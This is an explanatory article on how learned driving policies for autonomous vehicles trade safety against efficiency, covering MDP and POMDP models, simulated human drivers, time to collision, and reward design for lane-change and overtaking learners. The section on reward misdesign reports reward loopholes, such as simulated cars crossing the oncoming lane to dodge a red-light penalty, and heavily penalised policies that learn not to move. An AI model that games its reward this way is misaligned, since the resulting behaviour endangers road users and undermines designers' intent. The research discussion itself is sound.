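# Safety and efficiency in learned driving policies for autonomous vehicles, and how they infer other drivers' intentions

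## How does a self-driving car decide what to do in traffic, and why do safety and efficiency conflict?

In a self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, software steers, accelerates and brakes. Its driving policy is the rule that determines what the car does next from what it observes. Engineers once wrote these rules by hand, but today the policy is often a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training rather than from written instructions. In mixed traffic, where self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, a policy has to avoid crashes and reach the destination in reasonable time.

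Safety and efficiency conflict. Suppose a car joins a four-lane freeway in the rightmost lane and must take a left-hand exit 1,000 metres ahead. It has to change lanes three times, and at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) it has 33 seconds to do so. The next lane has a gap just ahead of a van. If the car moves over now, the van's driver may slow down gently or may have to brake hard. If the car waits, a better gap may open, or it may miss the exit. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated almost exactly this task in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*. The car whose decisions are being discussed, here the one heading for the exit, is called the ego vehicle.

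### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Perception turns camera images, radar echoes and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a van one lane to the left, 20 metres back and moving slightly faster. Prediction forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds. Planning then makes a tactical decision (take this gap, wait, or drop back to the next one) and works out a trajectory, the exact path and speed that carry it out. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

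Leading systems now learn most of this chain from data, but companies disagree about how many of its steps to keep separate. Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12, released in 2024, replaced everything between camera and actuators, including thousands of lines of hand-written code, with a single neural network, Nebot and Berrio Perez report. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes the developers Wayve and Waabi as taking the same "end-to-end" approach. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also uses large learned models. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network fuses the sensor data, a second interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's own trajectory. A separate layer, also AI-based, then checks that trajectory against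 physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since a standard based on long testing favours the company that has tested longest.

Many driving systems labelled "end-to-end" still compute maps, object lists and forecasts along the way, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Developers train these intermediate steps together to improve the final plan, instead of tuning each one separately. The output may be pedal and steering commands, a trajectory, or a probability distribution over trajectories. A decision such as taking the gap ahead of the van may be implicit in the resulting trajectory rather than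 made as an explicit step, but it involves the same trade-off between safety and efficiency.

### The decision as a mathematical problem

Researchers usually write that trade-off down as a Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of decisions that someone makes step by step while the situation changes in response. It has five parts:

- The states $s$ are the possible situations. On the freeway, a state holds the position and speed of every nearby car.
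- The actions $a$ are the options at each step. Sunberg and Kochenderfer give the ego vehicle up to ten: slow down, hold speed or speed up, each combined with moving left, moving right or keeping the lane, plus a braking action that always leaves a way to avoid a crash. It picks one every 0.75 seconds.
- The transition model $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action only, not on the earlier history.
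- The reward $R(s, a, s')$ is the score for that step. Here it is 1 for reaching the left lane in time, minus a penalty $\lambda$ if any car brakes hard and the same penalty if any car travels very slowly.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward 20 steps away counts for about 36% of its face value.

A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

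$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right], \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t).$$

There are two main ways to work out what the car should do. A planner uses an existing transition model to search ahead for a good action. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, making actions that earned reward more likely.

An MDP assumes that the ego vehicle can observe the whole state, but on a freeway it cannot. Its sensors measure the van's speed well enough, but not the driver's intention (the manoeuvre the driver is about to make) or type (a lasting trait such as aggressiveness or a preferred gap). A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) includes such hidden quantities in the state and adds a set of observations $o$ and a model $P(o \mid s', a)$ of how likely each observation is after action $a$ leads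 to state $s'$. In the simulated freeway, only the driver type is hidden.

Since the true state is unknown, the policy works from a belief $b(s)$, a probability for every possible state. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule updates it. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, give the update as

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}.$$

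The sum carries the old belief forward through the transition model, and the factor in front of it weights each state by how well it explains the new observation. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the ego vehicle initially considers a van driver equally likely to be timid or aggressive. The ego vehicle signals, and the van speeds up. If aggressive drivers speed up in response 60% of the time and timid ones 20%, the probability of "aggressive" rises from 0.5 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. A POMDP policy maps beliefs rather than states to actions, so acting partly to learn can be worthwhile. Lauri and colleagues describe a car that slows at an intersection without signals to find out what the other drivers intend, and gets through sooner as a result.

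### The simulated human drivers

The transition model has to contain some account of how people drive. In a great deal of simulated traffic, that account consists of two short formulas. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) covers acceleration and braking within a lane. It dates from 2000, when Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. The acceleration of a car is

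$$\dot v = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{g^*}{g}\right)^2\right], \qquad g^* = g_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\, b_{\text{comf}}}}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ is the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, $g$ is the bumper-to-bumper gap to the car in front (the leader), and $\Delta v$ is the closing speed (the car's speed minus the leader's). The driver's maximum acceleration is $a_{\max}$, and $b_{\text{comf}}$ is their comfortable braking rate. The exponent $\delta$, normally 4, sets how acceleration decreases as the car nears $v_0$. The desired gap $g^*$ is the sum of a standstill distance $g_0$, a distance that grows with speed through the desired time gap $T$, and an extra margin when the car is closing on its leader. For a typical driver at 30 m/s behind a car at the same speed, $g^*$ is 47 metres. If the leader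 is 5 m/s slower, it is 92 metres.

Lane changes follow a companion rule, MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, set out its two conditions. The first is a safety condition: the car that would end up behind must not have to brake harder than a limit, so $\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}$. The second asks whether the change is worth making:

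$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\,(\tilde a_n - a_n + \tilde a_o - a_o) > \Delta a_{\text{th}}.$$

Each $a$ is an acceleration given by the IDM, and a tilde marks its value if the car changes lanes. The subscript $c$ stands for the car considering the change, $n$ for its new follower and $o$ for its old one. The threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ stops drivers from changing lanes for a trivial gain. The politeness factor $p$ is the weight a driver gives to other people's acceleration, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (everyone counts equally). Suppose a lane change would increase the driver's acceleration by 0.8 m/s², reduce the new follower's by 0.9 and increase the old follower's by 0.1. A selfish driver would change lanes. At $p = 0.5$ the weighted sum is 0.4, which is still enough to justify the change. At $p = 1$ it is zero, so the driver stays in the current lane.

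Because each parameter has a plain meaning, a set of values amounts to a driver type. These are the ones that Sunberg and Kochenderfer used, slightly adjusted from those of Kesting and colleagues:

| Parameter | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed $v_0$ (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Desired time gap $T$ (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Standstill distance $g_0$ (m) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
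| Maximum acceleration $a_{\max}$ (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable braking $b_{\text{comf}}$ (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Politeness $p$ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Safe braking limit $b_{\text{safe}}$ (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Lane-change threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ (m/s²) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Results from such traffic depend on the settings of the IDM drivers, which vary between studies. *Flow* (2017), which describes a framework for studying mixed traffic, lists a time gap of 1 second and a standstill distance of 2 metres as typical. The freeway simulation in *Beyond corridor averages* (2026) uses 3 seconds and 5 metres. At 25 m/s, the desired gap is 27 metres with the first settings and 80 metres with the second, so a policy that looks skilful at merging with the second settings may only have had more room.

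The second caution is that these drivers do not normally crash. When comfortable braking would not be enough to stop for an obstacle, the IDM brakes harder than necessary until comfortable braking suffices again. This suits a model of traffic jams, but it makes collisions among the simulated humans uninformative in a safety study. Kesting and colleagues acknowledge that a safety simulation would need a model of human perception and reaction "with all its weak points", and that no general one existed when they wrote. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore count a run as unsafe if any car brakes harder than 4 m/s² or drops below 15 m/s.

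### Time to collision

Another common stand-in for crashes is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and course. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) traces the idea to Hayward in 1971. For two cars in the same lane, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and a truck 30 metres ahead is travelling at 24 m/s, the time to collision is 30/6 = 5 seconds. If the vehicles would never touch, the time to collision is infinite, even when one is tailgating the other at 5 metres and the same speed.

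*AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of computer-generated driving scenarios, sets its time-to-collision thresholds at 1 second for a near miss and 0.5 seconds for an unsafe event. But the braking needed at a given time to collision depends on the closing speed. To avoid hitting a car ahead that holds its speed, a car must brake at a rate of at least the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision. With 1 second left, a closing speed of 6 m/s requires braking at 3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. A closing speed of 20 m/s requires 10 m/s², more than the 8 m/s² that Sunberg and Kochenderfer take as the physical limit. This is why the review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) argues that time to collision must be interpreted in light of what the vehicle and its surroundings allow.

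### Two kinds of efficiency

"Efficiency" has two meanings in this field, and researchers do not always specify which one they mean. One is the ego vehicle's progress, such as how fast it reaches its destination or whether it makes its exit. The other is traffic flow, which is how many vehicles pass a point per hour and how smoothly they move.

A single lane change can help the driver who makes it and slow the traffic behind. Kesting and colleagues show this in a simulation of dense traffic on a ring road. One car changes lanes and leaves a short gap for the car behind, which brakes to restore its distance. Each driver farther back reacts a little late and brakes a little more, until one stops completely. The car that changed lanes is far ahead by then and loses no time. The resulting stop-and-go wave travels backwards at about 15 km/h, both in the simulation and on real freeways.

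### Why caution costs progress, and when it stops being safe

Caution mostly means lower speeds, larger gaps and more yielding. The cost to own progress is plain: a car that lets the van go by, and then the car behind the van, may run out of road. The cost to flow comes through the time gap. In dense traffic the IDM gives a flow of roughly

$$Q \approx \frac{1 - \rho\,(l + g_0)}{T}$$

vehicles per second in each lane, where $\rho$ is the number of vehicles per metre of lane and $l$ the length of a car. Take 50 five-metre cars per kilometre with a standstill distance of 2 metres. If everyone keeps a 1-second gap, 2,340 cars an hour get through. At 2 seconds it is 1,170, and everyone's speed halves too.

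Sunberg and Kochenderfer give two reasons why safety cannot always take priority over efficiency. First, another driver can always force a collision on a shared road, so engineers can only make unsafe situations less likely, not guarantee that collisions never happen. Second, passengers will accept only so much delay, and a car known for arriving five minutes after its competitors will lose riders to them.

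Past a certain point, more caution does not make the car safer. Suppose the ego vehicle slows to 15 m/s to wait for a comfortable gap while "normal" drivers come up behind at 33.3 m/s. A driver 60 metres back has a time to collision of 3.3 seconds. Slowing down also makes the lane change harder, because the ego vehicle now needs a much larger gap in the traffic. A "normal" driver at 33.3 m/s wants 52 metres behind a car at the same speed, but 234 metres behind one at 15 m/s.

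Caution can also make a trip less safe by keeping the car in traffic longer. When Sunberg and Kochenderfer raised the penalty for unsafe events, two of their simpler planners at one point did worse on safety per trip, although hard braking per kilometre went down. They attribute this to the more cautious plans keeping the car on the freeway longer, which left more chances for something to go wrong that the planner's inaccurate model could not predict. Whether a policy counts as safe can therefore depend on whether safety is measured per trip or per kilometre.

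### The Pareto front

A range of defensible policies lies between driving recklessly and being too cautious to move. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves on it in one objective without doing worse in another, and the set of all such policies is the Pareto front. For any policy off the front, some alternative improves safety or progress without reducing the other. Among policies on the front, a safer one always makes less progress.

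The usual way to pick a policy is to add the objectives into one score, $J = J_{\text{progress}} + \lambda J_{\text{safety}}$, and maximise that. The weight $\lambda$ says how much progress a unit of safety is worth, and reinforcement learning needs some such single number to train on. The method has a blind spot. Take three policies for the freeway exit:

| Policy | Exits reached (%) | Trips with an unsafe event (%) |
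|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 2 |
| Middling | 72 | 6 |
| Bold | 96 | 10 |

All three are Pareto-optimal. If each is scored as exits reached minus $\lambda$ times unsafe trips, Middling beats Careful only when $\lambda$ is below 3 and beats Bold only when $\lambda$ is above 6, so it never has the highest score. A weighted sum finds only points on the convex hull, the outline a string would follow if stretched around the outside of the front, and Middling lies inside that outline. Tossing a coin before each trip to choose between Careful and Bold would average 78% exits reached and 6% unsafe trips, which arguably makes Middling unnecessary. That works for averages over a fleet, but it is harder to justify to a passenger whose trip is assigned Bold.

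Even where there is no dent, someone has to choose $\lambda$, and its effect on behaviour is hard to predict. Instead of committing to one value, Sunberg and Kochenderfer run each planner at five values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 8, with 5,000 simulations per point, and compare the resulting curves. A planner is better if its curve lies closer to the safe-and-successful corner at most or all of these values, however bad one considers a missed exit to be.

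## What does a lane-change or overtaking policy learn from its reward?

Sunberg and Kochenderfer could run a planner at five values of $\lambda$ and compare the results afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually has to set the weights before training, because the reward function is the learner's only measure of good driving. The reward also tends to have more than two terms, and a typical lane-change reward adds up terms for speed, collisions, comfort and lane changes. The weights determine the trade-offs between these terms, whether or not anyone has worked out what those trade-offs are.

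### The usual set-up

In *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2018) trained a fairly typical policy to drive a simulated truck and trailer, 16.5 metres long, on a three-lane highway among eight cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and never change lanes. Once a second, the policy receives 27 numbers describing the truck's speed, whether there is a lane on either side, and each car's relative position, relative speed and lane. It then picks one of six actions: hold speed, speed up, brake gently, brake hard, move left or move right.

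The reward for each second is the distance the truck covers, as a fraction of what it would cover at its top speed of 25 m/s. A lane change subtracts 1 from the reward. Coming within a car's length (4.8 metres) of another vehicle subtracts 10. A collision, or driving off the road, also subtracts 10 and ends the episode.

The learner is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action. This is the total discounted reward to expect if the truck takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible from then on. The correct values satisfy the Bellman equation,

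$$Q^*(s,a) = E\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

so an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows. Training repeats a short loop:

1. The truck takes the action with the highest estimate or, some of the time, a random one. At first every action is random, and by the end one in ten is.
2. The program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory of 500,000 such experiences.
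3. It draws 32 of them at random, computes the right-hand side of the equation with the help of an older copy of the network, and adjusts the current network to shrink the difference.
4. Every 30,000 updates it refreshes the older copy.

After two million steps, the policy completed 1,000 new episodes without a collision, about 10% faster on average than a reference driver built from the IDM and MOBIL. At 800 metres each, these episodes total 800 km, which is statistically enough to rule out only crash rates worse than about one per 270 km.

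Much recent work replaces the Q-network with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, making actions that did better than expected more likely, and limits how much each update can change those probabilities. It can also handle continuous steering and acceleration. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that a small set of discrete actions restricts how flexibly a car can manoeuvre.

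Behind a car doing 20 m/s, the truck receives a reward of 0.8 per second instead of 1, so a lane change makes up for its penalty after about five seconds. When Hoel and colleagues left out that penalty, the policy kept requesting changes in opposite directions and the truck drove along between two lanes. Most of the deterrent against crashing comes from lost future reward rather than the crash penalty of 10, which equals ten seconds of driving at top speed. With $\gamma = 0.99$, driving at top speed forever has a discounted value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, all of which the truck loses if it crashes.

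This reward does not include the other drivers' comfort or delay. If the truck cuts in 5 metres ahead of a car, it receives a penalty of 1 for the lane change but none for the braking it causes, and an IDM driver will brake as hard as the situation requires. MOBIL has a politeness factor to account for effects on other drivers, but Hoel and colleagues set it to zero in the reference driver to make the comparison fair. The policy therefore learns to improve the truck's own progress, and any benefit to traffic flow is a side effect.

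### One reward in full

Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, used a similar learner with seven actions and a reward that includes comfort. For each second it is

$$r_t = -\sum_i f(\delta_i) \;-\; 0.5\,(v_t - v_d)^2 \;-\; 20\,n_t \;-\; 0.01\,(v_t - v_{t-1})^2 \;-\; 0.01\,c_t.$$

The first term penalises closeness to other vehicles in the same lane, using $f(\delta_i) = e^{-(\delta_i-\delta_0)}$ for a vehicle at distance $\delta_i$. This function is close to 0 at long range and reaches 1 at the minimum safe distance $\delta_0$. The second term penalises any departure from the desired speed $v_d$. In the third, $n_t$ is the number of vehicles at or inside the minimum distance, each of which counts as a collision. The fourth term penalises acceleration and braking, and in the last, $c_t$ is 1 if the car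 changed lanes.

Makantasis and colleagues set the five weights by trial and error. They warn that too small a weight on speed makes the car crawl or stop, and their own weights penalise slow driving heavily. With a desired speed of 21 m/s and speeds measured in metres per second, the penalty is 8 for each second spent behind a car driving at 17 m/s. After three seconds the total is 24, slightly more than the penalty for a collision, while the penalty for the lane change that would end the wait is 0.01.

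They also compared the learned policy with the best possible plans for the same objectives, to separate the effects of the reward from those of learning. Dynamic programming can compute these plans in a simplified simulator where every other car holds its speed, though far too slowly for use in a moving car. Across 400 one-minute runs at four traffic densities, the computed plans had no collisions and kept the car at its desired speed 72% to 87% of the time. The learned policy had two collisions, both in the densest traffic, and kept the car at its desired speed 56% to 73% of the time. Since both pursued the same objectives, the two collisions came from imperfect learning. In a more realistic simulator, the learned policy collided in 2% to 4% of runs until the researchers added separate safety rules.

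*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes known weaknesses in each kind of reward term. A flat collision penalty is the same for a slow bump as for a fast impact with a pedestrian. A fixed target speed doesn't adjust for traffic or weather. A car rewarded only for speed can score well while driving away from its destination. Penalties for hard braking, meant to keep the ride comfortable, may discourage the only action that would prevent a crash, but nine of the reviewed publications left comfort out of the reward entirely.

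### Overtaking, with and without oncoming traffic

Overtaking consists of moving out, passing and moving back, and some researchers reward each phase separately, according to the 2025 survey. The extra rewards help because success comes late, and a policy can do well at first and still fail. In *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025), a simulated car has to pass a single vehicle, which swerves slightly as the car approaches, and return to its lane before a finishing line. The researchers record "overtaken" separately from success, since a car may get past and then crash or run out of road. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) instead rewards progress towards the goal, which is intended to produce timely lane changes and fewer late, aggressive ones.

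Overtaking on a two-lane road requires a long gap in oncoming traffic. Suppose Hoel's truck, at 25 m/s, passes a car doing 18 m/s and leaves 20 metres before and after. It has to gain 61 metres on the car, which takes nearly 9 seconds. In that time, the truck and an oncoming car at 20 m/s together cover almost 400 metres. At a distance of 200 metres, the time to collision is 4.4 seconds for the oncoming car, compared with 29 seconds for the slower car ahead. Backing out also takes time, because the truck must first drop behind the car it was passing. *In the driver's mind* (2024) cites evidence that human drivers judge such gaps inconsistently.

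Hoel and colleagues trained the same algorithm on this task without retuning it. Two oncoming cars started between 300 and 1,100 metres away. By the end of training, the truck overtook in every test episode without a collision and drove 11% faster on average than if it had stayed behind. But the task was forgiving because the oncoming lane stayed empty after the two cars had passed, so a policy that waited about half a minute would always find a safe gap. In steady oncoming traffic, the policy would have to choose between a gap that might be unsafe and a long wait.

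That choice depends heavily on the crash penalty. A flat penalty works worst here, because the truck receives the same penalty of 10 for a head-on crash as for nudging a car it is following. Some newer rewards scale the penalty with speed. In *Pictura* (2026), it is a constant plus 0.1 times the car's own speed in metres per second. But at a given speed, the car still receives the same penalty for running into a slightly slower car as for hitting an oncoming one, where the closing speed may be ten times as high.

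### Rewarding a manner of driving

The most thorough examination of such rewards is by Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten closely, often writing to the authors for missing details. They then applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

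| Check | What counts as a failure | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Paying for a manner of driving instead of a result, without a safeguard | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| Preference order | A higher score for a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 |
| Indifference point | Accepting more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Bad habits that raise the score | One subtle case |
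| Missing outcomes | Something that matters has no term | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms measure the same thing | No count |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the policy behaves | 8 of 8 that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Leaving out the time step, discount factor or similar | 9 of 10 |

Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide the learner towards good behaviour. It is tempting in driving because the result of a trip is known only at the end, after hundreds of decisions. Some of the 13 papers rewarded staying in the middle of the lane, and others rewarded steering straight, overtaking, or not changing lanes. Each of these is usually good driving, but not always. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving to a lane farther from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. In the one subtle loophole that Knox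 and colleagues identify, a racing car rewarded for staying near the middle of the track stayed there even when a better line was available. Loopholes still occur in recent work such as *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), where cars avoided the penalty for running a red light by crossing through the oncoming lane.

Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. The best-known, from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell that Knox and colleagues cite, gives every state a potential $\Phi(s)$ and pays

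$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trip these payments cancel, apart from the starting potential, which no later action can affect, provided that the final state has a potential of zero. Take a bonus of 0.5 for each overtake. In the safe version, with no discounting, the car has to pay back the 0.5 when the other car passes it again. A plain bonus pays out again every time the ego vehicle drops back and repeats the manoeuvre. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee, or even separated the guidance from the result they wanted. *Driving Beyond Privilege* offers a recent alternative: the researchers train with a detailed reward, then transfer what the policy has learned to one with a sparse reward.

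### The crash rate at which a reward breaks even

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compare two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Anyone would choose the second, yet seven of the nine rewards for which they could calculate the scores rate the trip with the crash higher.

One of the seven is a 2019 highway reward by Min, Kim and Huh. At each time step it adds up to 1 for speed and 0.5 for any overtake, and subtracts 0.25 for a lane change and 10 for a collision. Assuming 30 steps per second, a kilometre at 80 km/h scores about 1,350 for speed, so the collision penalty cancels only a third of a second of driving. A one-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway scores about 670, while not setting out scores zero. The step length is a guess, because Min did not know it, but even at one step per second the trip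 that crashes would score about 15, still more than not setting out.

Where a reward does put the trips in the right order, the third check finds the crash rate at which driving and parking are worth the same. If $p$ is the probability that a trip succeeds, and $G$ the total undiscounted reward of a trip, the two break even when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

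For every trip that crashes halfway there are $p/(1-p)$ successful ones, so the distance driven per crash at this point is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}.$$

Suppose a policy gets 10 points for completing a 1 km trip, gets 5 for completing half of it, loses 50 for a crash and gets 0 for staying parked. A trip that ends in a crash halfway then scores $5 - 50 = -45$. If $p$ is the probability of completing a trip without a crash, driving and staying parked have the same average score when $10p - 45(1-p) = 0$. This gives $p \approx 0.818$, or 4.5 successful trips per crash, which is one crash every 5 km when the half kilometre before the crash is included. Any policy that crashes less often than that scores better than staying parked.

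In this example, the break-even distance per crash is the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. A designer who would accept no more than one crash per 500,000 km therefore needs a penalty of 5,000,000. Most published penalties are far smaller relative to the reward for driving. The two rewards that passed the second check break even at one crash per 0.11 km and one per 1.02 km. The first is for crossing intersections. A success scores 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting until time runs out −1, so a policy that crashes once for every five successful crossings scores about the same as one that always waits.

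Knox and colleagues compare these figures with the crash rate of drunk teenage drivers. They take the rate of police-reported crashes among Americans aged 16 and 17 and multiply it by 37, an estimate of the added risk from a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as these teenagers would be acceptable. The comparison is rough, though a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. A simulator may register contacts that no one would report to the police, several trip lengths are assumptions, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet road standards.

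### Why trained policies crash less than their rewards allow

A recent reward does better on the second check but little better on the third. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), a car gets 1 for reaching its goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. A crash scores worse than staying parked, as it should. But driving has the same expected reward as staying parked at $p = 0.5$, which is one crash per 1.5 trip lengths.

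The policy trained on this reward, by driving among copies of itself, crashes far less often than the reward would allow. It collided in 1.0% of trips among its own copies and in 2.7% when the other vehicles replayed recorded human movements. The truck policy of Hoel and colleagues shows the same gap. A truck that drives the first half of an 800-metre stretch at top speed and then crashes gets 16 points minus 10, which is still more than it would get by not driving. The trained truck nevertheless had no collisions in its tests.

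The indifference point is the crash rate at which driving becomes worthwhile under a given reward, but it does not by itself determine how often a trained policy crashes. Reducing crashes below that rate still increases the return. Under the reward of Cornelisse and colleagues, turning a crash into an arrival always adds 2 before discounting, however rare crashes have become. The crash rate also depends on how well the policy learns. When Hoel and colleagues kept the reward but used a simpler network, the truck collided in 14% of episodes.

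A lenient reward does the most harm when driving safely requires giving up something else, which for the 2026 policy is time. The reward has no term for speed, but the discount factor is 0.99 per tenth of a second, so an early arrival counts for more. The policy finishes in 38 steps on average, while a version that the researchers kept close to human driving takes 64. Arriving after 38 steps is worth $0.99^{38} = 0.68$, and after 64 steps 0.53. If the slow trip were perfectly safe and any crash on the fast one came halfway, the reward would favour the fast trip up to a crash probability of about 10%, which is a large risk to take to save 2.6 seconds.

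The penalty also matters when a car has to wait. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car facing an obstacle that blocks the road. A person would wait, but if the reward subtracts points for every second of delay, hitting the obstacle may score better. Knox and colleagues examined a reward for driving through a roundabout that subtracts 1 per second, 10 for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane. A car that waits out the 50-second limit scores −50, and one that crashes straight away scores about −11. A policy trained on open roads could have an excellent record and still make the wrong choice when it has to wait.

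### When the penalty is too large to learn from

Raising the crash penalty can teach the car not to move, a drawback that Knox and colleagues discuss. In the example above, with a penalty of 50, a beginner that crashes on 40% of trips averages −12 per trip and would score higher by staying parked. With a penalty of 5,000,000, even a policy that crashes once in 1,000 trips averages about −5,000. In both cases, training favors staying parked, so the car gets no practice at driving.

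In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a comparison policy trained with sparse collision penalties learned to barely move and completed hardly any routes. Its collision rate per kilometre was extremely high because it covered so little distance. With milder penalties, this excessive caution may be temporary. Hoel and colleagues trained a second policy that controlled only lane changes, while the IDM controlled speed. At first it learned to stay in its lane nearly all the time, but after about 600,000 training steps it was changing lanes when it needed to and kept up with the reference driver.

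In 2021, Knox and colleagues suggested, but did not test, starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well or raising the crash penalty during training. In the example, driving earns more reward than parking as long as the penalty is less than ten times the number of kilometres the policy currently drives per crash. The penalty could stay below 50 while the car crashes every 5 km, approach 10,000 once it crashes only every 1,000 km, and end at the full 5,000,000. Because the final reward is the intended one, the lower early penalties do not change which policy is best.

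The schedule would solve the problem of the car that won't drive, but the policy would then crash too rarely to learn much from crashes. Cornelisse and colleagues trained on 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving. At an average of 10 m/s that is 20 million km, so a policy that crashed once per 500,000 km would crash about 40 times during training. A designer can also take the acceptable crash rate out of the reward and impose it as a constraint.

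### Choosing the weights later, or learning them

Several 2026 systems leave the choice of reward weights until after training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum of terms such as collisions, leaving the road and comfort. At the start of each episode, it draws random weights for every simulated car and gives them to the network as an input. One policy can then drive cautiously or aggressively, depending on the weights it receives. *CounterPlay* (2026) builds on a policy of the same kind, with adjustable preferences for safety, comfort, lane position and speed, and fixes these preferences when the policy is deployed.

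This reduces the computation needed to trace an approximate Pareto front, since one network covers many values of $\lambda$, but the rewards can still be lenient. *Pictura* draws its penalty for leaving the road from between 0 and 3, against a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. With one goal per trip, and ignoring the other terms, rewards and penalties cancel out at one such failure per 3.5 trip lengths, even at the maximum penalty. Someone must still choose the setting used on the road, and Knox and colleagues point out that their checks apply to that choice too.

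Ranking safety strictly above progress would not spare the designer from deciding how much crash risk to accept. A parked car is safer than any moving one, so progress would never affect the policy's choice. For progress to count, the designer would have to set a crash rate below which the policy can consider it.

Another approach is to learn the reward from people, either from recordings of their driving or by asking which of two drives they prefer. *DriveVLM-RL* draws part of its reward from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. Knox and colleagues argue that nobody can verify any learned reward without already knowing the right one. Comparing a crash with a parked car still gives a partial test, because it requires only the reward's scores.

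They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms share a unit and need no weights. Some prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death in 2020. If a kilometre of travel brings a net benefit of $1, a reward using that value breaks even at one death per 11.6 million km, before counting injuries and damage. People may find that rate too lenient or too strict, but its meaning is clear enough to debate, unlike that of a weight of 20.

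## What do hard safety limits cost in speed and missed gaps?

A car trained with a crash penalty large enough to match human safety can learn not to move. The designer can instead keep a moderate reward and restrict what the policy may do. This limit can apply to the average risk of a trip or to every action. Both kinds of limit reduce the car's progress somewhat, because it brakes earlier or passes up a gap it could have used.

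### A budget for risk

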